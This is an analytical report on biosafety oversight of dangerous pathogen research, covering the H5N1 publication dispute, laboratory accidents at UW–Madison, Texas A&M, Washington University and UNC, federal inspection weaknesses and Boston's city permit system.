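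The board had some new evidence when it changed its advice, so it did not necessarily give way to pressure. A censored version also looked less workable than before, because scientists and health officials in many countries would have had a claim to the missing details. But the split over Fouchier's paper shows that experts with the same evidence could still disagree about the danger. Both votes were about publication and did not settle whether the laboratories should have made the viruses.

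The failure was that nobody referred the project, before it began, to a reviewer whose job was to ask whether it should go ahead. In January 2012 flu scientists agreed to pause this kind of work, and in March the government told its agencies to screen the research they fund for the risk of certain kinds of misuse. Both measures came after the original experiments, but the new policy moved part of the review to an earlier stage.

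In August 2014 Reuters reported that over the previous two years the board's responsibilities had shrunk, its meetings had been cancelled and nearly a dozen members had been abruptly dismissed. The report drew on agency documents and interviews with seven current and former members. NIH's parent department said the changes reflected what it needed from the board, and denied that NIH had sidelined it. Whichever account is right, the members had little protection from the officials they advised.

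### Containment and justification

Whether the containment is adequate is a separate question from whether the research should be done. Much of the argument over H5N1 came from people answering one question when their opponents had asked the other.

An experiment is justified only if its expected benefit is larger than the expected harm from an escape of the virus, misuse of the results, and less careful laboratories that copy the work. Better containment makes an escape less likely, and a biosafety committee can usefully assess the probability of an escape from its own buildings. But the committee has no control over laboratories elsewhere, and its members may have no special knowledge of how much a flu experiment would help public health.

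The scientists had serious answers to both questions. When they ended their pause in early 2013, they argued that the benefits outweighed the risks if laboratories did the work at an enhanced form of BSL-3. They hoped mainly for early warning. If researchers know which changes help bird flu spread between mammals, they can look for those changes in wild strains. PBS Wisconsin later described the Madison research as a possible foundation for an early warning system. On containment, Kawaoka showed journalists around his laboratory and explained its safety procedures. Rebecca Moritz, who worked in the university's biosafety office at the time, told The Intercept that he was one of the most compliant scientists she had worked with, if not the most.

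Moritz found it disheartening that people were really "debating the ethics of a set of experiments". Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, thought that was the right debate to have. "We should be brave enough to say that some experiments should not be done," he said. Jesse Bloom, who studies how viruses evolve at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle, compared the issue to medical experiments on prisoners, which scientists came to reject as unethical even though they produced useful information.

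Bloom's comparison shows that useful results do not by themselves make research acceptable, but it does not show that the flu work belongs in the same category as the experiments on prisoners. Those experiments wronged identifiable people, whereas the main objection to the flu work is that it carries a small chance of enormous harm. Evidence about accidents is therefore directly relevant to the flu work. If a laboratory's *p* were higher than it had claimed, it would need a larger benefit to justify the same experiment.

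### A spill and a needlestick, November 2013

On 9 November 2013, a researcher in Kawaoka's laboratory dropped a plate and spilled about 8 millilitres of liquid containing a modified H5N1 virus. Some landed on his protective suit, which left two to three inches of skin bare at the ankles. A week later, a researcher stuck himself with a needle that carried a different modified strain. University policy did not allow needles for the task he was doing.

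Neither researcher became ill. Flu rarely spreads through the skin, and the university said that neither strain was known to spread between mammals. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers biologist, said that a strain partway to spreading between mammals would still be a serious concern. Kawaoka replied that the mutation came from a patient sample, and that his laboratory had not tested how well the virus spread or used it in animals.

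The researcher took an antiviral drug about two hours after the needlestick and quarantined at home, while his family moved to a hotel. The university's biosafety officer wrote to NIH the next morning and called this "an exceptional response".

NIH staff learned in follow-up calls that the university planned to have all workers exposed to H5N1 quarantine in their own homes, including those at high risk of infection. But in a plan NIH received in May, Kawaoka had described a "designated quarantine apartment". University officials said that he and the administration had misunderstood each other. In letters included in The Intercept's *UW Madison Lab Accident Reports to NIH* (2022), NIH objected that many homes share air with other households and are hard to decontaminate. In mid-December, NIH gave the university about a week to find another place for quarantine and fix the problems with needles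 and bare skin, and said it might otherwise suspend or end Kawaoka's grant.

The university had chosen home quarantine after discussing the options in 2012 with its health care providers and public health officials, who expected complications with a hospital. Moritz told The Intercept that they feared putting medical staff at risk and tying up an isolation bed. According to NIH, officials also mentioned the stress on the quarantined worker. Ebright found these reasons unpersuasive because hospitals, unlike homes, have isolation rooms and supervision. For a high-risk exposure, NIH had the stronger argument, because the worker's household and neighbours had not agreed to any of the risk.

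On 20 December the university agreed to use its hospital, and on 24 December NIH said it was satisfied. NIH had barred work with strains that spread between mammals until the new plan was in place, but by the university's account it had done no such work since January 2012 and planned none for several months. The ban therefore held up little research, and the threat to the grant mattered more.

In the dispute over bare ankles, the university told NIH that federal select agent inspectors had visited ten times, including eight inspections that covered this class of flu virus, and had never called its protective clothing inadequate. After the spill, the Department of Agriculture wrote that the researcher had worn appropriate equipment, but it changed its position in December, after the university's call with NIH. The university also pointed out that the section of the Guidelines NIH cited did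 not specifically forbid exposed skin. It seems unfair to blame only the local committee for missing a requirement that federal inspectors apparently missed too.

The biosafety committee approved the research in April 2012, and the problems arose afterwards. A researcher did not follow the rules on needles, and nobody seems to have compared the quarantine plan sent to NIH with the university's actual policy until an accident made the difference matter. NIH was able to correct both problems only because the university had reported the accidents. When the university filed its form three days after the needlestick, the biosafety committee had not yet reviewed the accident.

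The Intercept examined 18 years of accident reports to NIH and found no other case in which the agency threatened to withhold funding. Moritz thought NIH reacted harshly because this kind of research was politically controversial. Jessica Tucker of NIH denied that such decisions were political. The timing makes Moritz's explanation plausible, but NIH also had a specific reason for concern, because the university's policy contradicted a plan that NIH had received in an application to do the most contentious experiments.

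The public learned of one accident 18 months later and of the other only in 2021. In the meantime, the government paused funding for some of this research in 2014 and later replaced the pause with a federal review. It made both decisions without a public account of what had happened in one of the two laboratories that started the debate. In 2023 UW–Madison described its correspondence with NIH as "straightforward", although NIH had threatened in those letters to end a grant.

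### The disconnected air hose, 2019

On 9 December 2019, a trainee in Kawaoka's laboratory was watching two senior scientists take samples from ferrets in an H5N1 transmission experiment. The hose that supplied clean air to the trainee's respirator came loose. *Dec. 9, 2019*, an account on UW–Madison's website, says the hose was loose for a matter of seconds during a break in the sampling. The ferrets were in filtered cages, and the scientists had already decontaminated the work area.

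University safety officials consulted infectious disease specialists and decided that the trainee had not been exposed, or even potentially exposed. UW–Madison's *Response to GOP congressional inquiry* cites the brief duration of the disconnection as a reason.

The word "potentially" matters because of NIH's reporting rules. According to the form the university used in 2013, institutions had to report a BSL-3 accident immediately, instead of within the usual 30 days, if it caused "an overt or potential exposure". If the loose hose was neither a potential exposure nor a significant accident, the university had no reporting deadline.

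In April 2023 the investigative reporter Alison Young accused the university in USA Today of failing to report the incident promptly. According to WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher and colleagues demand answers on biosafety incident at UW-Madison*, she wrote that the laboratory told the CDC at once but took ten days to tell NIH programme staff, and that the trainee went into quarantine and was later released. The formal report to the NIH office that oversees the Guidelines, UW–Madison (2020), is dated 10 February, 63 days after the incident. Young also wrote that the university never told the public or the local and state health authorities. The university replied that her book on laboratory accidents distorted the facts.

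The two sides disagree more about what the event meant than about what happened. A few seconds without the hose, with the animals in filtered cages, probably posed very little danger. The quarantine does not prove otherwise, since it makes sense to isolate someone while doctors work out whether there is a problem. But if the event counted as a potential exposure, even ten days was too long, and 63 days was late by either of NIH's deadlines.

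The weakness was again in the checks after approval. The university decided whether its own accident was serious enough to require a report, much as the Venter Institute had decided which of its own projects needed review. The CDC, at least, had an early chance to question that judgement, but no outside body appears to have overturned it, and the university itself made the belated report to NIH.

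In 2013, the university told NIH about the needlestick the morning after it happened, and a month later NIH was threatening Kawaoka's grant. Two incidents cannot show that the threat slowed later reporting, but an institution has an incentive to define "potential exposure" narrowly when early reports can put a grant at risk.

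## Unreported infections at Texas A&M and in the NIH accident files

Laboratories that handle select agents answer to a biosafety committee and to inspectors from the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC runs jointly with the Department of Agriculture. Unlike NIH, the programme can enter a laboratory unannounced, halt its work and refer it for fines. At Texas A&M University, its inspectors were much better at punishing violations than at finding them. This suggests that a lack of legal power is not the main reason committees miss what goes wrong after approval.

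### An infection that nobody reported

On 9 February 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M helped with an experiment that exposed mice to airborne Brucella, a select agent that causes a flu-like illness in people and can attack the nervous system. She knew the equipment but normally studied tuberculosis. She had no federal permission to work with Brucella, and the university had no permission to do experiments with the airborne bacteria. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, reported in *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007) that the bacteria probably entered through her eyes during cleanup, because her glasses did not fit tightly enough for this microbe.

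CDC inspectors made a routine visit 13 days later. They recorded 47 violations of the rules, but none of those that later came to light. They could not have found the infection, because the researcher felt well for more than six weeks after the experiment. Her doctor first diagnosed flu, and a state laboratory confirmed the real cause on 16 April.

The inspectors had a better chance of noticing that people were working without permission. The government later alleged that the university had no record of who had entered at least seven rooms used for select agent work. If those records were already missing in February 2006, a routine inspection should have found that. Hammond, whose Sunshine Project exposed the case, told Congress that the inspectors had also missed poor ventilation of the equipment used in the mouse experiment and a 2004 accident with a Brucella-contaminated needle.

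The researcher told the university about her diagnosis, but the university did not tell the CDC. In November 2006, staff from the GAO, which audits for Congress, visited the campus and asked whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent. All the key officials who knew about the incidents were at the meeting, but none mentioned them, so the GAO's visit, like the inspection, failed to uncover them.

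Ignorance of the rules may explain part of this. The university's biosafety officer told GAO that he had no training in biosafety and had taken on the job when his predecessor retired. He was also the deputy to the official responsible for select agents, but did not know what that role involved. Ignorance is a weaker explanation for the silence in November, and it does not explain why the officer's report on the infection, dated June 2006, discussed incidents from 2007.

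### One page, then 3,000

The Sunshine Project asked Texas A&M for its accident records under the state's public records law. The university first sent one page. Hammond kept writing for several months, and the local district attorney, who enforces the law in that county, became involved. By October 2007 the university had produced about 3,000 pages it had originally said did not exist. The pressure also led the university to report the Brucella infection to the CDC, about a year late.

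GAO says the group came across the lapse by chance, while reading unrelated documents. The discovery also depended on the laboratory belonging to a public university in a state with a strong records law. Hammond found that many private laboratories were not subject to any such law, and that the CDC refused all his requests for select agent records. The CDC would not confirm or deny that its report on Texas A&M existed, although The Dallas Morning News had already posted the report online.

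### The stop order and the fine

Once the CDC knew about the infection, it acted quickly. Its inspectors returned in April 2007, this time looking for specific violations. On 20 April the agency ordered the university to stop Brucella work in the affected laboratory and all experiments with airborne select agents. It later extended the order to all select agent work on campus, the first time it had stopped such work at a whole institution. Inspectors visited again in July. The investigation found unauthorised access, missing vials and animals, and signs that several workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever.

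The Q fever cases led to an argument about what counts as an exposure. Blood tests had shown raised antibody levels, which suggest past contact with the bacterium but do not show when or where it happened. The university said one worker had worked in a laboratory in China where the bacterium was present, and another had had high levels for years. The CDC thought the exposures had happened at Texas A&M. An official quoted in Campus Safety's *Texas A&M under Investigation for Missing Disease Reports* said university policy had not required reports of exposure alone until April 2007.

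After agreeing to report raised antibody levels, the university told the CDC that it would count an exposure only once a worker had symptoms. Only about half of people infected with Q fever become ill, so this rule would leave about half of infections unreported. CDC officials objected that waiting for symptoms could endanger the worker and, with a contagious disease, other people. They also conceded that "exposure" needed a clearer definition, which they were drafting. The university had a reasonable point about the blood tests, but it chose a definition that suited its own interests.

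Occupational Health & Safety's *A&M to Pay $1 Million for Safety Failures at Biodefense Labs* (2008) reported that the university's president, Elsa Murano, announced a $1 million settlement on 20 February 2008, seven months into the shutdown. It was the largest penalty the government had imposed under the select agent rules. A government spokesman quoted in CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* said the maximum was $500,000 per violation and that there had been more than a dozen violations, so the total could have exceeded $6 million.

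Murano told The Scientist that the university had itself proposed the large sum, as an example to others (*$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*). Asked whether the university acknowledged the safety breaches, she said "essentially, yes". HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the official record of penalties, states that every institution that settled denied liability. The university's chancellor had been more direct when the CDC published its findings, saying, "We can't always assume we're doing what we're supposed to do" (CIDRAP, *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab*).

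Legal power clearly affected the response. NIH had closed its inquiry into the Venter Institute's nine unreviewed projects without a penalty, whereas the CDC shut down a university's entire select agent programme. But an activist found the problem through a records request.

### More reports after the scandal

By mid-2007 the CDC had learned of only 15 exposures to select agents since the start of 2006, according to KentWired's *Texas A&M failed to report safety problems in lab, documents show*. About 400 facilities and 15,000 people were handling these agents. The number of reports then rose, and Hammond found at least seven reports of incidents in Texas in 2007, several of them from Texas A&M.

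The timing suggests that the increase came from better reporting, although more accidents could also have caused it, since high-containment laboratories were multiplying and new ones had inexperienced staff. The University of Texas at San Antonio and the University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston each gave Hammond an accident report from after the scandal broke. Both said they had no record of any incident with these agents, even a false alarm, before April 2007. Both programmes were long-running, so their first incidents are unlikely to have happened just after Texas A&M got into trouble for hiding one.

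Two other institutions, the University of Texas at El Paso and a University of Texas health centre in Tyler, still said they had no records of any possible exposure over seven years, even to much milder microbes. Hammond suspected that they were either not recording accidents or withholding the records. A small laboratory might really have had no accidents, but outsiders could not tell it from one that had failed to report them. GAO told Congress that nobody knew whether Texas A&M was "the tip of the iceberg or the iceberg".

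### GAO's five tests

Ten years later, GAO assessed the inspectors. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) uses five criteria that the office had already applied to nuclear safety and to oil and gas, where accidents are also rare but can do great damage:

- **Independence:** the regulator is structurally separate from the organisations it oversees.
- **Ability to perform reviews:** it has the access and working knowledge to check whether they follow the rules.
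- **Technical expertise:** it has enough qualified staff to assess safety and security.
- **Transparency:** it gives key information to the people whom the work affects most.
- **Enforcement authority:** it has clear and sufficient power to make organisations comply.

The select agent programme fell short on all five. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture both owned laboratories that the programme inspected. To reduce this conflict of interest, they agreed that each would lead inspections of the other's laboratories. The agreement took full effect in 2015, but Agriculture's inspectors led at least three inspections of their own department's laboratories after that. Officials said they had overlooked the change. Using the agencies' own inspectors had a practical advantage, because they could consult the agencies' scientists about unfamiliar techniques.

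GAO's experts also thought that inspectors spent too much time on security. Inspectors counted vials and checked that a "Rob" in one record was the "Robert" in another. Laboratories had reported no thefts since 2003, but serious accidents kept happening. In 2015 the Department of Defense discovered that one of its laboratories had accidentally sent live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years.

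Agriculture officials replied that the programme was required to focus on security, and that checking a lock is easier than judging whether people work safely. Both points are fair, but they do not excuse the routine inspection at Texas A&M, because handling select agents without clearance is a security problem.

Most inspectors had advanced degrees, and most of the laboratories GAO interviewed considered the inspection reports fair. The main difficulty was workload. In 2016, 27% of the CDC's inspection reports missed a 30-day target, and one took 224 working days. The Department of Agriculture had a security specialist inspecting ventilation systems. Late reports can delay repairs. Slow approvals also hurt research, and one laboratory said it had lost a grant while waiting more than a year for permission to change its work.

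The programme did not tell the public, or even other laboratories, where registered laboratories were, which agents they held or how they had broken the rules. Some laboratory staff wanted more openness so they could learn from each other's accidents, but others thought the public already knew enough.

The programme had suspended or revoked ten registrations between 2003 and 2016, only one of them at a federal laboratory. No federal laboratory had paid a fine. The health department's inspector general argued that such a fine would only move money within the government, and that a plan to correct the problem works better. That argument is reasonable, but the programme had also failed to refer two incidents at the health department's own laboratories in 2014, although it had referred other laboratories for similar failures.

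GAO based its findings on documents, a meeting of 18 experts and interviews with 18 laboratories it chose for variety. These sources are good evidence of weaknesses in the programme's design, but they cannot show what share of violations inspectors miss.

GAO now lists all 11 of its recommendations as implemented. The two agencies adopted a joint procedure for inspecting each other's laboratories and commissioned an outside review of the programme's independence. They also began scheduling inspections using a risk score based partly on a laboratory's past violations. A hidden accident does not raise a laboratory's score, so the new system would still depend on someone reporting the kind of incident Texas A&M concealed.

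### A chikungunya infection in St. Louis

Because the select agent programme discloses so little, the fullest public account of American laboratory accidents comes from NIH records. Journalists and activists obtained more than 5,500 pages of them, including accident reports from 2004 to 2021. The Intercept's *Student Infected With Debilitating Virus in Undisclosed Biolab Accident* uses files that the outlet requested itself and others from Hammond and Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The records describe hundreds of accidents, most of which did not cause an infection and many of which involved fairly harmless microbes.

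One of the infections happened at Washington University in St. Louis in 2016. A graduate student was working alone on a Saturday in a BSL-3 laboratory with a mouse that carried a genetically altered strain of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause lasting joint pain. She grazed her finger with a needle, saw no blood and told nobody. Four days later she developed a fever, and she then told her supervisor about the needle.

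She recovered within days, and there is no sign that she infected anybody. But people with chikungunya have the most virus in their blood in the first four days, and a mosquito species that can spread it was common in southern Missouri. Scott Weaver, a chikungunya expert at the University of Texas Medical Branch, called the risk of her passing it on very small but not zero. If she had reported the injury at once, she could have stayed indoors for those four days.

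The university reported the infection to NIH. Susan Cook, the university's biosafety officer, wrote that the biosafety committee's October meeting would include a discussion of how to prevent needle injuries. The minutes of that meeting show no discussion of the infection. Cook told The Intercept that most discussions of individual injuries are "too granular" for the minutes.

The committee may still have discussed the case. But Cook's explanation is hard to accept, because an infection in a BSL-3 laboratory was surely one of the main points NIH expected minutes to record. The public heard nothing about the infection until The Intercept published the records.

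NIH told the university that it was concerned about the four-day delay, and asked it to investigate thoroughly, improve training and consider different needles. The correspondence ended there. Within 14 months, two more researchers at the university had pricked themselves with needles while working with mice infected with chikungunya. Cook considered these cases a success, because both people reported the injury immediately and neither was infected. NIH was less satisfied, and after the first case it "strongly" recommended more training.

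The delay in St. Louis was short compared with some others. In 2015 the University of Minnesota told NIH about four incidents it had failed to report, one of them from 2013. It found them only because a journalist asked its biosafety committee for information. In another case, a committee chair reported a violation six years after it happened. In the reports from 2004 to 2017, Klotz found seven other infections that laboratories had at first missed or not reported. These are only the cases that eventually reached NIH, so the true number is probably higher.

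NIH rarely did more than ask for improvements. The Intercept's *Accident With 1918 Pandemic Virus Raises Questions About Pathogen Research* describes a 2011 accident at Mount Sinai School of Medicine in New York, where a ferret bit a researcher three days after the animal was given a strain of the 1918 pandemic flu. Mount Sinai reported the bite to NIH and to both select agent agencies, and sent the researcher home for a week of unsupervised quarantine. An NIH spokesman said the home quarantine was acceptable because a bite did not count as a high-risk exposure.

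### Coronavirus accidents in North Carolina

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill did report 28 accidents between January 2015 and June 2020. Six involved laboratory-made coronaviruses, according to ProPublica's *Here Are Six Accidents UNC Researchers Had With Lab-Created Coronaviruses*. Infected mice bit two researchers, another mouse escaped briefly, and there were three spills. None of the reports describes anyone falling ill, though two do not give the final outcome.

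The most worrying case occurred in February 2016, when a mouse infected with a type of SARS coronavirus bit through two pairs of gloves and into a researcher's finger. The medical director of the university's health clinic discussed isolating the researcher, but she instead spent the next ten days going about her life in a surgical mask and reporting her temperature twice a day. In April 2020, a mouse with an altered form of the Covid-19 virus bit another researcher, apparently without breaking the skin, and the university told that researcher to quarantine at home for 14 days.

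The 2020 bite was milder but led to a stricter response, probably in large part because scientists knew by then that people without symptoms could spread the new virus. NIH, the CDC and the university all declined to say why the researcher did not have to quarantine in 2016, and NIH said that each institution was responsible for assessing such risks. The university's clinic and safety officials seem to have made these decisions, and ProPublica's account of them does not mention the biosafety committee.

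When ProPublica asked UNC Chapel Hill for the incident reports, the university blacked out the names of the viruses and how scientists had altered them. ProPublica's *Near Misses at UNC Chapel Hill's High-Security Lab Illustrate Risk of Accidents* explains that these redactions were contrary to the NIH Guidelines. ProPublica complained to NIH, which said it had reminded the university of its obligations, but the university still did not release the information. NIH eventually confirmed that several of the incidents had involved SARS-type viruses, but it would not say how scientists had changed them.

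The university said it had notified the proper agencies and taken corrective action, and that its coronavirus research had contributed to promising Covid-19 treatments. Regulators had the reports, but outside experts told ProPublica they could not judge the danger without knowing which viruses were involved. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, saw no reason for the secrecy, because the research was unclassified and the scientists would eventually publish it.

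### What accident counts measure

It would be a mistake to conclude from 28 reports that North Carolina was more dangerous than a university with none. The number of reports depends on how honest and careful an institution is, and on which rules apply. The same needle injury could produce two federal reports, one or none:

| Microbe and laboratory | Report to the select agent programme? | Report to NIH? |
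|---|---|---|
| Genetically altered select agent, institution bound by the NIH Guidelines | Yes | Yes |
| Unaltered select agent, any registered laboratory | Yes | No |
| Other genetically altered microbe, institution bound by the Guidelines | No | Yes, if significant or a potential exposure |
| Other genetically altered microbe, company not bound by the Guidelines | No | No |
| Other unaltered microbe, any laboratory | No | No |

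Other rules, such as those on workplace injuries, may still apply in the last two rows. But adding the two federal totals will count some accidents twice and miss others.

The rules also set different thresholds. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Haines and Gronvall, 2023) points out that the select agent programme requires a report even when the possible exposure is minimal. If somebody in full protective equipment drops a vial in a BSL-3 laboratory, that counts as a release. The 193 release reports the programme received in 2018 include events this minor. Some types of accident have no reliable total. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found that nobody knew how often laboratories had failed to fully inactivate dangerous pathogens between 2003 and 2015.

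Incentives distort the counts further. An institution that reports an accident can expect bad publicity and, as at Wisconsin, a possible threat to its grants, while one that stays silent is fined only if somebody finds out. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of that is one in ten. Most select agent fines before 2008 were between about $12,000 and $50,000, so the expected fine for silence would have been $1,200 to $5,000. With a $1 million fine, it would be $100,000, not counting the cost of a shutdown.

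Large penalties for concealment can therefore increase reporting, but only if there is a real chance of discovery. Another approach is to reduce the negative consequences of reporting. In 2007 GAO pointed to aviation, where investigators analyse mistakes without attributing them to any one person, and experts told the office that some anonymity would encourage laboratory workers to report. Federal advisers later recommended a similar system for select agents. Haines and Gronvall found that nobody had created one, and that the government had not adequately addressed 17 of the 33 reforms that two expert panels had proposed after a series of accidents in 2014.

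## City review of pathogen research in Boston

A laboratory in Boston that works at BSL-3 or BSL-4 needs the city's permission as well as its own biosafety committee's. The city does not employ the scientists or pay for the research, so it has neither of the conflicts of interest that critics see in university committees and NIH. Its rules apply regardless of who funds the work, which is how city officials came to approve a coronavirus experiment in 2022 that the scientists' federal funder did not know about.

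### Why two cities wrote their own rules

City review in the Boston area began in Cambridge, where Harvard wanted in 1976 to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA work that needed more than basic containment. Some of Harvard's own scientists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called the public hearings at which David Clem complained about the NIH policing research that it funds. The council obtained a temporary halt to the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents, which concluded that the work could go ahead with extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that made the NIH Guidelines binding on everybody in the city, including companies with no NIH money. Thirty years later, only two large biotechnology companies gave Hammond their minutes, and both were based in Cambridge.

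Boston followed with an ordinance in 1981 and a regulation on recombinant DNA in 1994, according to a timeline by Muchohi (2019), the city's director of biological safety. Then Boston University decided to build a BSL-4 laboratory in the South End. Much of the work there would involve dangerous natural microbes, which the Guidelines do not cover. Miller noted in *Boston to regulate research* that the federal government had mandatory rules for select agents but none for biosafety.

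In September 2006 the Boston Public Health Commission, the city's health department, adopted its own rules for all BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. Kristin Golden, its policy director, told The Daily Free Press, a student newspaper, that the commission had designed them "very much with the [planned] Level 4 lab in mind". She said opponents of the laboratory had been "very vocal" in the process.

The opponents had a reason to want a reviewer other than NIH, which had helped pay for the building and also produced the risk assessment that found minimal danger to the neighbourhood. Residents challenged the assessment in court and lost in 2014. Boston University's *NEIDL Takes Two Steps toward Full Operation* reports that the judge called the process "a thorough one". The conflict of interest therefore does not seem to have produced a careless assessment.

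### From the university committee to the city

Under the Boston Public Health Commission's *Biological Laboratory Regulations* (2019), a laboratory needs a permit that it renews every year. Each new high-containment project then goes through these steps:

1. The university's biosafety committee reviews and approves it. The committee must include two community members with no tie to the university, and the commission has to approve the choice of one of them.
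2. The university files the project with the commission at least 30 days before work starts.
3. For a BSL-3 project, the commission's executive director decides. For a BSL-4 project, the Boston Biosafety Committee reviews it first, and then the director decides.

The Boston Biosafety Committee is an advisory group of at least seven scientists and residents. The director appoints them for two years and can remove them only for cause, which is more protection than members of the federal biosecurity board had. But the director or a deputy chairs the committee, so it is not very independent of the official it advises.

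The city council has a smaller role. When the Boston Biosafety Committee recommended a BSL-4 permit for the university in March 2015, one condition was that the council get 30 days' notice of every new BSL-4 project. *NEIDL Biosafety Level 4 Permit Application* (Farland, 2015) lists this as a notification, with no power to refuse. The 2019 regulation gives councillors no part in the decision.

The council is not known to have stopped or changed a project after a notice. Its main decision about the laboratory was a general vote in 2014, 8–5 in favour of allowing BSL-4 research, according to The Daily Free Press. At a city hearing on BSL-4 approval in 2017, Councillor Tito Jackson spoke in the public comment period like any other speaker. Boston University's *NEIDL Researchers Present Case for Next-Level Research* reports that he was the only opponent among 19 speakers.

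The health commission has much stronger powers. Its staff can inspect a laboratory with or without warning, fine it $1,000 a day for each violation, revoke its permit after a hearing, or close it at once if there is an immediate threat to public health. The university must give the commission its biosafety committee's complete minutes every year. The commission also bans any research on high-risk microbes if government secrecy would prevent the commission from fully knowing about the work.

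Its rule against making microbes more dangerous is weaker. The ban covers only research with no "peaceful purposes", and a university scientist can almost always name one. The ban would not have stopped Kawaoka's bird flu experiments. The clause also forbids research that could "reduce" a microbe's resistance to treatment, which is surely the opposite of what its drafters meant. Farland quoted the same wording in 2015 and the 2019 revision kept it, so probably nobody has ever had to apply the clause.

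### A hybrid coronavirus, October 2022

The Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus caused milder disease than earlier strains. Mohsan Saeed, a virologist at Boston University, wanted to know whether this was because of its spike protein, the part that lets the virus into human cells. His team made a hybrid virus by combining Omicron's spike with the rest of a strain from early in the pandemic, and tested it in mice at BSL-3. They posted the results online on 14 October 2022, before peer review.

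Eight of the ten mice infected with the hybrid died or had to be killed. So did all six infected with the original strain, according to Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?*. None of the mice infected with Omicron died.

Within days the Daily Mail reported a "deadly Covid strain with an 80 percent kill rate". GBH's *Boston University defends COVID-19 research, calling criticism inaccurate* (2022) pointed out that neither this article nor a later one by Fox News mentioned that the original strain had killed every mouse. The 80 percent figure is also a poor guide to the death rate in people, because scientists had engineered these mice to be highly sensitive to the virus. *NEIDL Researchers Discover New SARS-CoV-2 Weak Spot* (2023), from the university's research news site The Brink, puts the death rate among human patients with the original strain at under 5%.

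The university replied that the hybrid was less dangerous than the original strain. The mouse results alone are weak evidence for that. Only two of the 16 mice survived, and if the two viruses had been equally deadly, both survivors would still have been in the hybrid group 38% of the time (10/16 × 9/15). Ronald Corley, the laboratory's director, said that the original strain kills 80 to 100% of such mice, a range that includes the hybrid's result. The hybrid was also weaker in cell cultures, which is better evidence. The mouse deaths gave no reason to think the hybrid was deadlier than the original.

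The hybrid was deadlier than Omicron, though, at least in mice. David Ho, a virologist at Columbia University, saw value in the research but worried about a virus that could evade many antibodies, as Omicron does, "and yet is more pathogenic than the current version of Omicron". So whether the virus had become more dangerous depends on which parent you compare it with. Saeed chose the original strain because that is the custom in the field and because nearly all of the hybrid's proteins came from it.

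Comparing the hybrid with the viruses already circulating is a more useful way to judge the risk of an escape. Jesse Bloom, the virologist who had criticised the bird flu work, made roughly that comparison and still thought the risk was fairly low. Newer variants had already outcompeted both parent viruses, so the hybrid was unlikely to spread widely.

### Two approvals and an uninformed funder

Boston University said that its biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had both approved the research. Its public statements did not describe what either body had asked about this project, but the rules give a good idea of who had to consider what:

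| Body | Its question about a BSL-3 project | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| University biosafety committee | Are the containment, procedures and training adequate? | Approved |
| Boston Public Health Commission | May this project go ahead in the city? | Approved |
| Boston Biosafety Committee | None required, since it reviews individual projects at BSL-4 | No review required |
| City council | None, since its notices concern BSL-4 | No notice required |
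| NIH's infectious disease institute | Does a project it funds need extra federal review? | Nobody asked it |

Emily Erbelding, an official at the infectious disease institute, told the news site Stat that the university should have discussed the experiments with the agency beforehand. CIDRAP's *Lab-made SARS-CoV-2 study prompts gain-of-function questions* reports that the team's original grant application had not precisely specified this work. Federal rules required extra review of research funded by the health department if it could be "reasonably anticipated" to make a potential pandemic pathogen more virulent or transmissible.

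In a statement in The Brink's *NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain* (2022), the university gave two reasons for not asking. It said that it had paid for the experiments itself, with NIH money going only into tools and equipment the team used, and that there had been "no gain of function".

The argument about money may have been correct under the rules, though even the laboratory's director found them unclear. Offord's *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus* repeats the director's remark to Stat that "It is a murky world." But if the argument is right, a university can take an experiment out of federal review by paying for its last stage. Nothing suggests that Boston University paid in order to avoid review.

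The second reason is less convincing, because the question was what the scientists should have expected, and the university answered it with a result they obtained later. The university added that it would have stopped the work and reported any sign of a gain, but by then the virus would already have existed. Saeed's team had grounds to expect something milder than the original strain, since they were adding a part from a milder virus. Syra Madad, a member of the federal biosecurity board, nonetheless told Zimmer and Mueller (2022) of The New York Times that the proposal appeared to meet the criteria for federal review. Other scientists thought it would have passed that review.

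Researchers could ask the agency before starting such work. Luis Martinez-Sobrido and Chengjin Ye at the Texas Biomedical Research Institute, who wanted to do nearly identical experiments, contacted the agency, which was already funding them. The agency and their biosafety committee approved the experiments on condition that they halt and report if the virus became significantly more dangerous. Ho also often checked with officials about what needed review, but he scaled back one project that the agency had not funded and left its findings unpublished because he worried about how officials would react.

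### An inquiry about acknowledgements

According to The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University's COVID-19 research*, NIH said it had neither reviewed the experiments nor issued awards for them, and was examining whether its rules applied. Its letter to the university on 20 October, *Preprint with Dr. Mohsan Saeed as corresponding author* (Lauer, 2022), was much narrower. Lauer, who was in charge of NIH's outside research grants, asked why the paper cited five NIH grants and how those grants related to the experiments, but did not ask about the safety of the hybrid or whether it should have had a federal review.

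Five days later Waters (2022), the university's head of research, answered that the team should not have cited three of the grants. The scientists had used tools and cells produced under those grants, but the new research was outside the grants' scope. The other two grants had paid for equipment used in the study, so citing them was proper. Waters promised a corrected paper and clearer guidance for staff.

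NIH does not appear to have published an answer to its original question. When Nature published the finished study in January 2023, *Coronavirus ‘chimera’ made in lab shows what makes omicron seemingly less deadly* (Achenbach, 2023) still described confusion over who had funded the work and whether it had needed more oversight. The correction may have been right under NIH's citation policy, but it removed the most visible sign of a federal connection, so readers of the next such paper would have less reason to ask about one.

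### What the city layer adds

The city had a record of the project when the federal funder did not, because a Boston permit depends on where the work happens. Tying permits to location solves much of the referral problem, but it does not settle whether an experiment is worth doing, which neither the city nor the university committee is set up to judge.

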